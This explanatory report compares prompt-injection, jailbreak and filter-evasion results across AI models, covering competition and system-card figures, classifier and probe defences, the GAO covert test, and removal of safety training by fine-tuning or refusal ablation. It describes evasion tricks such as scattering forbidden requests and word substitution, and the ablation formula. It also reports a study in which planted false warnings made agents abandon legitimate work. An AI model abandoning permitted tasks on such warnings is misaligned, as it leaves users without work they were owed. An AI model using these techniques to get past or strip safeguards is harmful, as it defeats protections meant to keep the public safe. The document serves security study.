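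Real attackers would usually have a harder job than the participants, who could read the whole conversation before the planted text and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. But a hijack that the user could easily notice did not normally count as a success, so agents took the harmful action more often than the rates suggest. Participants also had only one turn to influence the agent, whereas a real attacker might be able to build up to the harmful request over several.

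More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was weak and not statistically significant (−0.31). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability.

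The evidence that the training recipe matters is indirect. The organisers did not vary any model's training, but inferred its importance from the large differences between equally capable models and from the low attack success rates of the Claude and GPT families. With only 13 models, they could also easily have missed a moderate effect of capability, and within the Claude family the more capable models did resist better.

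*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when it gave 19 models long command-line tasks and planted attacks in files, settings and program output. Attack success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% and again correlated only weakly (−0.28) with scores on a general knowledge test. Most of the attacks failed, yet no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs. Models that resisted an injection usually continued with the task, which is a different behaviour from refusing a forbidden request.

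Gemini's result also shows that adversarial training does not guarantee resistance to manipulation. Google had hardened Gemini 2.5 against planted instructions before the competition, yet the Pro version came last. Attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots and 8.9% of the time when it used ordinary tools. Google's published work concentrated on attempts to extract private information, so the training may not have covered enough of what participants tried. The kind of training used for Meta's 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model nearly eliminates simple attacks, but the model was one of four open-weight entrants, a group that Dziemian and colleagues describe as generally less robust.

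The organisers then ran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. Training seems to have removed the easy attacks and left ones that exploit something more general in how language models follow instructions. One participant wrote 63 closely related attacks that presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

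Fake reasoning was the most successful technique overall, succeeding in 4.3% of attempts compared with an average of 3.2%. This would be expected from role confusion, though the difference is small. The organisers had also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, so fake reasoning might work better or worse when a model produces its own reasoning.

### Results for newer models

Gray Swan has since turned the competition into a benchmark with new scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results on 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic chose attacks that had worked on several models and ran its own models without extra safeguards. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The fifteen-attempt rate was 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The lowest rate among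 other companies' models was 16.5%, for Muse Spark, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. Anthropic tested those models through their public services, which may have included filters.

These attacks were fixed in advance, so Anthropic also used attackers that improve with practice. For coding and computer use, it ran Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, with 200 attempts per scenario. For browsing, it used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with extended reasoning on and extra safeguards off. The number in brackets is how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt.

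| Model | Coding (40 scenarios) | Computer use (14 scenarios) | Browsing (129 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23) | 7.14% (7) | 31.5% (81) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8) | 0.82% (4) | 29.7% (71) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7) | 2.25% (4) | 0.93% (9) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13) | 0.54% (1) | 3.70% (11) |

Opus 4.8 looks secure on the fixed benchmark, where a single attempt worked 0.5% of the time, but professional testers hijacked it in nearly a third of their attempts in the browser. The scenarios differ, so the attackers' skill can't explain the whole gap. But a buyer who had seen only the benchmark result would have had no warning that the testers could hijack the model so often.

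Similarly, Mythos 5 resisted nearly every attack in the coding test, but browser attacks against it succeeded 29.7% of the time, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5, a smaller and less capable model. Resistance learned in one setting evidently doesn't always carry over to another. Mythos 5 was the version Anthropic supplied to vetted customers, so a customer whose agent browsed the web would have depended heavily on the separate safeguards that screen web pages and tool calls.

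OpenAI also reports a large improvement. In its own test with GPT-Red, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks planted in outside content, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate. But OpenAI uses GPT-Red for training as well as testing, so the result partly measures how well the model has learned to resist the kinds of attacks it was trained on.

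Results for the three GPT-5.6 models depend heavily on the choice of attacker. In OpenAI's test, attacks succeeded least often against Luna (2.94%), followed by Terra (3.32%) and Sol (3.77%), according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The order reversed when Anthropic ran the Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

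OpenAI also ran a Gray Swan test on Astra, in which attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 2.0% for Opus 5, because OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks and tested Astra with its safeguards on. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0% on OpenAI's set and 20.0% on Anthropic's, so OpenAI's set may well be harder to resist. Astra is better compared with Sol on the same attacks, where its rate was more than two-thirds lower.

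### Why fifteen attempts gain less than expected

If each attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts would be about 3.0% (1 − 0.998^15). Anthropic measured 2.0%. Rounding could explain much of this gap, because a true rate of 0.15% would also appear as 0.2% and would give 2.2% after fifteen attempts. Rounding can't explain the gap on GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt on that model succeeded 3.1% of the time, so fifteen independent attempts would have about a 38% chance of at least one success, almost twice the measured 20.0%.

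The main reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. According to OpenAI's description of the benchmark, the published figure is the chance of at least one success in each scenario, averaged over the scenarios. If 27 of the 28 scenarios were completely secure and each attempt on the last one succeeded 5.6% of the time, the average for one attempt would be 5.6% divided by 28, or 0.2%. Fifteen attempts on the weak scenario would succeed at least once about 58% of the time, and dividing that by 28 gives 2.1%, very close to what Anthropic measured. Further attempts on the secure scenarios would achieve nothing, and successes after the first on the weak one wouldn't raise the figure.

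The computer-use test provides a real example, unlike the invented one above. Shade made 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 with extended reasoning on, 200 in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 attempts (0.54%) worked, all in a single scenario, where the success rate was therefore around 7.5%. If the risk had been equal in every scenario, those 15 successes should have been spread across about nine of the 14.

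An agent can thus be easy to hijack on one task even if its average hijacking rate is low. Planting instructions at random will usually fail against Opus 5, but an attacker who knows the weak task and can get material in front of an agent doing it has a much better chance. In the invented example, that attacker would succeed more often than not within fifteen tries. An organisation that uses such an agent needs the rates for its own tasks, which an average over 28 scenarios can't provide.

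### What the training costs

Fixed tests become less useful as developers train against the attacks in them. Anthropic has retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had reached almost perfect scores, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own injection tests for the same reason. High scores on such tests have not reliably shown how well models resist attackers who adapt. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human testers reached success rates of 100% against models with nearly perfect benchmark results. The problem is not limited to training, since adaptive attackers have also beaten many defences placed around the model.

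Adversarial training can also make a model omit harmless text that looks like an instruction. This is easy to miss because most tests record only whether the model obeyed the planted instruction. Suppose an analyst asks for a full translation of a foreign report, and one paragraph contains the sentence "Send all inquiries to the ministry." The model should translate the sentence without acting on it, but a model trained heavily against injections may leave it out. That model would pass the security test, and the analyst would have an incomplete translation with no sign that anything is missing.

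Hermon and colleagues built SecFid to test whether a model can resist planted instructions without dropping text it needs. It has 1,168 translation, editing, extraction and counting examples, each with an instruction planted in text that the model needs for its task. Security is the share of cases in which the model does not carry out the instruction, and fidelity is the share in which it keeps the text. The original Llama 3.3 70B scored 47.8% for security and 96.5% for fidelity. With SecAlign, security rose to 99.3% but fidelity fell to 71.0%. Defensive Tokens, a method that adds specially trained markers to the model's input, reached 98.1% security on a smaller Llama model but only 46.3% fidelity.

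The commercial models show a similar trade-off. Claude Opus 4.6 was more secure than GPT-5.4 (85.2% against 74.0%) but less faithful (67.7% against 83.2%). These security scores are worse than the rates in system cards, but many of the planted instructions in SecFid are harmless, such as a question about which state a university is in, and a model that answers it makes a mistake without endangering anyone. Giving seven commercial models more time to reason raised their average security from 70.5% to 83.1% and left fidelity almost unchanged.

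For an intelligence analyst, missing text could be as harmful as a hijack. A hostile author could word a passage as a command to try to make the agent leave it out. The agent probably omits such text because of the choice of y during training. SecAlign rewards an answer that does not follow the injection, but does not specifically reward preserving the injected words. Hermon and colleagues retrained a SecAlign model to prefer keeping the text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On an editing task not included in the training, fidelity rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, and security stayed above 99%. Most of the lost fidelity was avoidable in this model, but it was small and the only one they tested.

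Attackers can also exploit a model's caution. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted false warnings, such as an urgent compliance hold, in documents that agents had to read. The warnings gave agents a reason to abandon legitimate work without asking them to do anything harmful. With their ordinary instructions, Gemini 3 Flash abandoned 9.8% of 51 tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro 21.6% and GPT-5.4 27.5%.

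Xiao then added an instruction to put caution first, and the rates rose to 86.3% for Gemini, 64.7% for DeepSeek and 41.2% for GPT-5.4. Gemini still completed 96% of the tasks when there was no false warning, so an ordinary test of usefulness would not have revealed the problem. The experiment shows what could happen if a developer rewarded models for stopping at anything suspicious, but it doesn't show that adversarial training has this effect, because the extra caution came from an instruction.

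Warning a model about attacks can still be worthwhile. Nguyen and colleagues added protective instructions that reduced the success rate of a set of especially successful attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%, although some models then did worse at their tasks. It is hard to make an agent doubt an attacker's planted orders without also making it believe planted warnings, and both depend on whether the agent can tell who wrote the text.

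Xiao's remedy was to label each piece of information by how far the agent should trust it, and to tell the agent to check any warning against official records before stopping. On a smaller set of 15 document tasks, Gemini completed 13% of those with false warnings when told to put caution first, and all of them with the labels and checks. GPT-5.4 improved from 33% to 73%. Xiao supplied correct labels for the experiment, but a real organisation would have to produce its own and keep attackers from changing the records. When Xiao altered the official records too, the agents stopped in at least 93% of cases, which was the right response to the evidence they had.

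## What do output filters stop, and what is lost when they are lifted?

The best-documented filters stop nearly all attempts to extract forbidden information on the few subjects they cover, and they block few harmless requests. Other filters look for planted instructions in the material an agent reads. A developer can switch off either kind without the other, and Anthropic's descriptions of Claude Mythos mention lifting only the filters on forbidden subjects. When Anthropic tested its models against planted instructions with the filters off, the number of successful hijacks sometimes barely changed and sometimes rose more than tenfold.

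### Training a filter from written rules

Anthropic's filters descend from a method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) designed to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method starts with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what is allowed and what is not. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to acquire restricted chemicals.

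A helpful-only model writes thousands of requests and answers, some allowed by the rules and some forbidden. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and wraps some of them in known jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues add harmless text from contractors and use all of this data to train two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. If a new danger appears, they can rewrite the rules and generate new examples.

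After each fragment of text the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The user can therefore read the answer as it appears, but the system can't take back what it has already shown.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by filters and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so the researchers built a more practical version for chemical weapons. On jailbreaks held back from training, the model refused over 95% of attempts with the new filters and 14% without them. The filters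 increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

### A cheaper design

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described how attackers had beaten the earlier design. Some scattered a forbidden request through harmless text, which got it past the input filter. Others had the model replace sensitive words with innocent ones, so that the answer looked harmless to an output filter that couldn't see the question.

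These tricks can make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The loss varies, though, so an attacker may find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

To fix this, the researchers used a single classifier that checks the answer together with the question. It roughly halved the rate of serious jailbreaks but cost 50% more to run. They then cut the cost by running a cheaper check first, so that the classifier examines only suspicious conversations.

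The cheap check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of numbers the model computes as it processes a fragment of text, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The model already computes a, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per fragment for a probe on a mid-sized open model, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the probe's scores over neighbouring fragments so that one alarming word doesn't trigger it.

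In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted combination of the two scores. A false alarm from the probe usually leads only to a second check, so the developer can set its threshold for flagging very low. The table compares the four systems the researchers tested. A serious jailbreak is one that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in substantial detail.

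| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 28 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computing, but the evidence that it is more secure is weaker. Attackers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on it. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the system in the row above, they would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that earlier system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

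The new design also explains less of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% than it seems to, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. All these rates include correctly blocked requests, so the share of harmless requests refused is even lower.

### Claude Fable's filters

Anthropic uses the same arrangement for cybersecurity in Claude Fable 5. A probe screens all traffic, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags. If their combined result classifies the work as forbidden, the system stops Fable. Anthropic's apps then fall back to Opus 4.8 automatically and notify the user. Software that connects to Fable directly gets an error with a reason, unless its developer has enabled the fallback.

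Output filters may block a model well into a task. In a test of writing exploits for the software that runs web code in Chrome, the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 of a possible 300 turns. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks because it considers them the main route to widespread abuse.

The weaker the older model is, the more the fallback reduces the danger. Without filters, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts on a part of the Firefox browser, while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. Vetted customers with the cybersecurity filters lifted get the stronger model's full ability, as does anyone who steals one of their accounts.

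Anthropic also tested whether an automated attacker, built on a helpful-only model, could use other models to complete forbidden cybersecurity tasks. The attacker completed 57% of them with Opus 4.8, which has lighter filters, and 5% with Fable 5. An outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single requests, and none worked on Fable 5.

Skilled attackers who invent their own methods do better. The UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to single questions about attacking computer systems. About two days later, it could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete one. Anthropic says it expects the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and plans to update them when someone publishes a universal jailbreak. It had to update them within weeks,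 adding the filter that Poireault described in July.

Fable's filters also block harmless work. Anthropic acknowledged putting coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the five-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on a coding test to cybersecurity filters that fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Lifting the filters changes very little outside the subjects they cover. Anthropic sent both versions of the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5, with its filters on, responded harmlessly 96.9% of the time, and Mythos 5, without them, did so 97.1% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Refusal training accounted for nearly all the harmless responses to these requests.

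### Which filters do privileged users lose?

A filter trained to recognise weapons chemistry or malware is not designed to stop an order to forward the analyst's files. Anthropic has other safeguards against prompt injection, which it tests separately on agents that write code, operate a computer or browse the web.

Descriptions of Mythos concern the filters on forbidden subjects. On the launch page for the 5.2 models, Anthropic says that Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards exist "to guard against misuse". Mowshowitz says that Mythos differs from Fable only in having more permissive safeguards, "primarily in biology and cybersecurity". Neither mentions lifting the protections against planted instructions. Anthropic has also published test results for Mythos 5 with those protections switched on, so a customer can evidently have one kind of filter without the other.

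This still does not confirm that every Mythos customer has the injection safeguards. Anthropic describes them as features of its own agent products, such as its browser extension, so a security firm that connects Mythos to its own software may not get them, regardless of which subject filters its agreement lifts. The public documents are too vague to show which kind of filter, if any, has been lifted for military customers.

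Lifting a subject filter could make some agents harder to hijack. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. The earlier results make this plausible for coding, where, without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 7.03% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.45% on Mythos 5. A planted document that discusses malware might trigger the cybersecurity filter, which would pass the task to the more easily hijacked fallback model. A customer without that filter would stay on the more resistant model.

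In the browser, switching from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 might instead help. With the safeguards Anthropic had deployed in June, attacks there succeeded 6.5% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8.

### Hijacking tests with safeguards on and off

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports tests of agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. Against Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded in 11 of 14 scenarios (78.6%) without safeguards and 8 (57.1%) with them. The safeguards therefore blocked every attempt in only three more scenarios.

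With so few scenarios, small differences mean little. The same safeguards appeared to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 more vulnerable, with attacks succeeding in seven scenarios instead of six. The success rate on a single attempt is a steadier measure, and the safeguards reduced it from 17.8% to 9.7% for Opus and from 12.0% to 8.0% for Sonnet.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in browser environments with attacks that professional testers had developed against Opus 4.6. The attacks hijacked it in 1 of 148 environments without safeguards and in none with them. These low rates may overstate how well Mythos Preview resists attacks in general, because an attack made for one model can fail on another for reasons that have little to do with that resistance.

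Two months later, Anthropic published results from a new browser test with stronger attacks and 129 environments. Attackers hijacked Mythos Preview in 19 of them without safeguards and in 8 with safeguards. The table shows how many environments or scenarios had at least one successful attack when extended reasoning was on.

| Test | Model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 8 |
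| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 3 |
| Browser, April 2026, 148 environments | Claude Opus 4.6 | 119 | 11 |
| Browser, April 2026, 148 environments | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 6 |
| Browser, April 2026, 148 environments | Claude Mythos Preview | 1 | 0 |
| Browser, June 2026, 129 environments | Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 | 5 |
| Browser, June 2026, 129 environments | Claude Mythos Preview | 19 | 8 |
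| Browser, June 2026, 129 environments | Claude Mythos 5 | 71 | 25 |

After the June test, Anthropic built new safeguards, and with these in place no attack on either Mythos model succeeded. But Anthropic built them in response to the attacks that had succeeded against Mythos 5, so a perfect score on the same test is weaker evidence than it looks.

Safeguards made much less difference to coding agents that already resisted attacks well. They reduced the attack success rate against Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41% of attempts. The number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11, which Anthropic attributes to chance.

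### How much protection came from the filter?

The computer-use results make it possible to compare the value of adding a filter with the value of using a better model. These are the success rates for a single attempt:

| | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.32% |

Moving from unprotected Opus 4.6 to protected Mythos Preview reduces the rate by about 17.5 percentage points. If the safeguards are added first, they account for 8.1 points, or 46% of the reduction. If the model is changed first, that change accounts for 17.4 points and the safeguards for only 0.1, or less than 1%. Because the split depends on the order, percentage points can't show how much each layer contributed.

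Ratios give a more stable comparison. The safeguards divided the attack success rate by 1.8 on Opus 4.6 and by 1.3 on Mythos Preview. Switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview divided it by 41 without safeguards and by 30 with them. So in this test, changing the model reduced the success rate far more than adding safeguards did. Mythos Preview is also more capable overall, so the difference between the models can't all be attributed to adversarial training.

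The June browser test gave the opposite result, with safeguards making more difference than the choice of model. Without safeguards, attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in 81 environments and Mythos Preview in 19, about a fourfold difference. Adding safeguards to Opus 4.8 reduced its number from 81 to 5, about sixteenfold. Customers cannot apply the ratios from either test to other models or tasks.

### When do two layers multiply?

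An attack succeeds only if it gets past both the model and the filter. The chance of this is

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter fails, given that the model fails)

Suppose 10% of attacks work on the model and the filter misses 10% of attacks. If these failures are independent, the filter misses a tenth of the attacks that work on the model, so 1% of all attacks get through. If the filter misses the same attacks that work on the model, 10% get through and the filter adds no protection.

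The June browser results show that we can't assume the safeguards will block the same share of attacks on every model. On Opus 4.8, they reduced the success rate from 31.5% to 0.5% of attempts, so they let through about 1 in 60 of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. On Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured a drop from 5.9% to 2.0%. That is about twenty times the rate of roughly 0.1% that would have resulted if the safeguards had let through the same share as on Opus 4.8.

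One explanation is that a more resistant model already blocks the obvious attacks, and those that still succeed are disguised well enough to get past the filter too. This can't be the full explanation, because without safeguards Mythos 5 was almost as easy to hijack as Opus 4.8, yet the safeguards let through more than a fifth of the attacks that worked on Mythos 5. Different attacks may have worked on each model, or the safeguards may have suited Opus better.

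Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts and found that two filters complement each other better when they examine different things. Two classifiers that both examined the text tended to give similar scores, and combining them helped only modestly. A probe on the model's internal activity agreed less with the text classifiers, although the researchers had trained it on the same kind of examples. Combining the probe with a text classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the best weighting of the two scores on the same attacks they used for the comparison, which slightly overstates the benefit, but averaging the scores worked almost as well.

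The same arithmetic applies to lifting a filter. If a filter lets through one in ten of the attacks that succeed against the model, removing it makes successful attacks ten times as common. If 0.1% of attacks succeed against the unfiltered model, the success rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, which an organisation might accept, but if 30% succeed, it rises from 3% to 30%. How safe it is to lift a filter for a privileged user therefore depends mostly on how well the model resists attacks without it.

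### The GAO test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether ordinary users could get past the safeguards on public AI systems. Its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), covers the four most used platforms (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini). GAO ran the tests in the spring and dated the report October 16. ABC News reported the findings in November in *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

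GAO investigators chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. They posed as ordinary users and tried to obtain a plan. All four produced one in less than 12 hours. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

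The safeguards on all four platforms responded in every case by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. A test that recorded only whether the safeguards responded would have given every platform a perfect score. Detecting a dangerous conversation is evidently much easier than stopping a user who can rephrase the request and try again.

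GAO did not measure how much the safeguards slowed its investigators. That would have required a comparison with an unprotected model, or with people who had only a search engine. GAO also identified the platforms only by letter and tried each on only one scenario, so the results can't show which company's safeguards are strongest.

They also don't show how well filters like Constitutional Classifiers work on the subjects those filters cover. Sharma and colleagues built theirs to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic later added cybersecurity. Questions about a conventional bomb or a physical attack on a substation may fall outside these subjects. If so, the investigators probably had to overcome mainly the model's trained refusals and the platform's more general checks.

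## How does a model change when its safety training is removed?

Removing a model's trained refusals often changes its other behaviour. The model's knowledge of weapons or malware stays almost the same, but the model will now share it. Some models also become less accurate, agree with deluded users, or continue to comply with requests after an operator tells them to refuse. These side effects depend heavily on the removal method, and a careful developer can avoid many of them.

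### Three routes

Fine-tuning to remove safeguards trains the model further on examples of compliance with harmful requests. This training adjusts weights throughout the model and can change behavior other than refusals. Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident.

Refusal ablation suppresses one component of the model's internal activity without any training, either temporarily while the model runs or permanently through an edit to the weights. Hobbyists and companies publish many such models online as "abliterated" or "uncensored". *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) points out that the label is only the publisher's description, so it does not prove that the publisher changed nothing else.

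The third route is to train an assistant without ever teaching it to refuse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that OpenAI made this way. OpenAI removed safety-related requests and refusals from the data it used to turn the base model into an assistant, then rewarded the model for answering every query. The resulting model follows instructions, unlike a base model, so it is a better comparison for the ordinary product. This route requires the base model and the means to train an assistant, while the other two require only a finished model's weights.

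### The refusal direction

A model computes a list of thousands of numbers for each fragment of text. We can picture this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction is a particular mixture of the numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the average numbers that harmful and harmless requests produced in 13 open-weight chat models. In each model, they found one direction that largely controlled whether the model refused.

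Ablation removes the part of the activity that lies along this direction:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

Here x is the activity, r is the refusal direction with its length set to 1, and r · x is how far the activity extends along r. Everything at right angles to r stays the same. Without the component along r, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When the researchers added the refusal direction to the activity during harmless requests, the models refused those. One declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous".

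Removing safety training by ablation is cheap because, unlike fine-tuning, it doesn't require adjusting the weights over many steps or providing examples of the desired answers. Arditi and colleagues estimated that the computing would cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion weights.

The edit worked less well in some cases. Llama 2 70B came with standing instructions that included safety guidelines. The ablated model complied with 62.9% of harmful test requests without those instructions, but only 4.4% with them. Qwen 72B complied with nearly 80% either way.

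Later work has also found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Most pairs had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. But removing one direction left other components of refusal in place, which may be why ablated models still refuse some requests.

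Models that reason at length before answering seem harder to ablate. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) tested three ordinary models and three reasoning models related to them. Ablation reduced refusals by an average of 74% in the ordinary models but only 29% in the reasoning models. In one reasoning model, the refusal rate fell from 81.2% to 70.6%.

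A model that has stopped refusing can still represent a request as harmful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the internal directions for harm and refusal in the open-weight GPT-OSS are almost at right angles, with a similarity of 0.16. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers 138 models, finds that harmful and harmless requests remain distinguishable when harmless training weakens refusals. A simple classifier could separate them almost perfectly from the model's internal state at the end of the user's request, even in models that complied with most of the harmful ones. The distinction faded elsewhere in the processing, most of all in the models that complied most.

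A probe like the one Anthropic uses to screen Fable's traffic might therefore still detect harmful requests after the model stops refusing them, if the probe reads the model's internal activity at the right point.

### The safety gap

If safety training removed dangerous knowledge, undoing it would leave a compliant but ignorant model. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights. They estimated each model's "effective dangerous capability" before and after removing its safeguards:

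effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the model's score on multiple-choice questions about weapons-relevant subjects such as biology. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. The safety gap is the difference between the results with and without safeguards.

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while the modified models complied with up to 95%. The modification hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. At 95% compliance, these accuracies would give capability scores of roughly 0.52 and 0.81, while most of the original models scored below 0.05. The safety gap therefore grows with model size, because removing refusals makes more dangerous knowledge available from a larger model.

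The multiple-choice test is a reasonable way to separate knowledge from willingness. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that ablation leaves the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged, even on subjects where it makes the model more willing to answer in full. But the formula overrates weak models, because each question has four options and a model that knew nothing but complied with everything would score about 0.25 by guessing. Choosing the right letter is also much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overestimate the danger.

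### The tampering study

Developers have so far had little success in making refusals harder to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways. Most of the attacks fine-tuned the weights, some with harmless data, and one altered the model's internal activity as it ran. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth.

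Answers to harmful requests received scores from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on it. Without the limit on how much ability a model could lose, some results would have overstated the danger. The most compliant version of one Qwen model scored only 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%, and would have been little help to a criminal.

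Five of the 21 models were versions of the same Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The most effective of these defences reduced the worst score by 0.12, but it had cut the model's knowledge score from about 45% to 18% even before any attack. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks without a large loss of ability. Some helped against a weaker attack that used less training and very little harmful data. Booster, for example, reduced the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might protect against accidental damage, or slow an attacker who can add only a few examples to someone else's training data.

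The University of Waterloo's announcement of the results, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, describes the 21 as among the most popular open-weight models. All were small, with at most 8 billion weights, and several were base models never trained as assistants. But the researchers also ran a few of the attacks on two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, and got scores of 0.86 to 0.93. Size therefore offered no obvious protection, although the largest open-weight models remain untested.

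### Fine-tuning compared with ablation

Halloran's six models allow a direct comparison of the two methods. Each method removed more refusals than the other on three of the models, but fine-tuning did much more damage. The table shows the average change from the original models.

| Measure | Fine-tuning | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| General abilities | 13.4% lower | 2.2% lower |
| Wrong answers about common misconceptions | 8.9 points higher | 3.6 points higher |
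| Summaries with factual errors | 41.2 points higher | 1.7 points lower |

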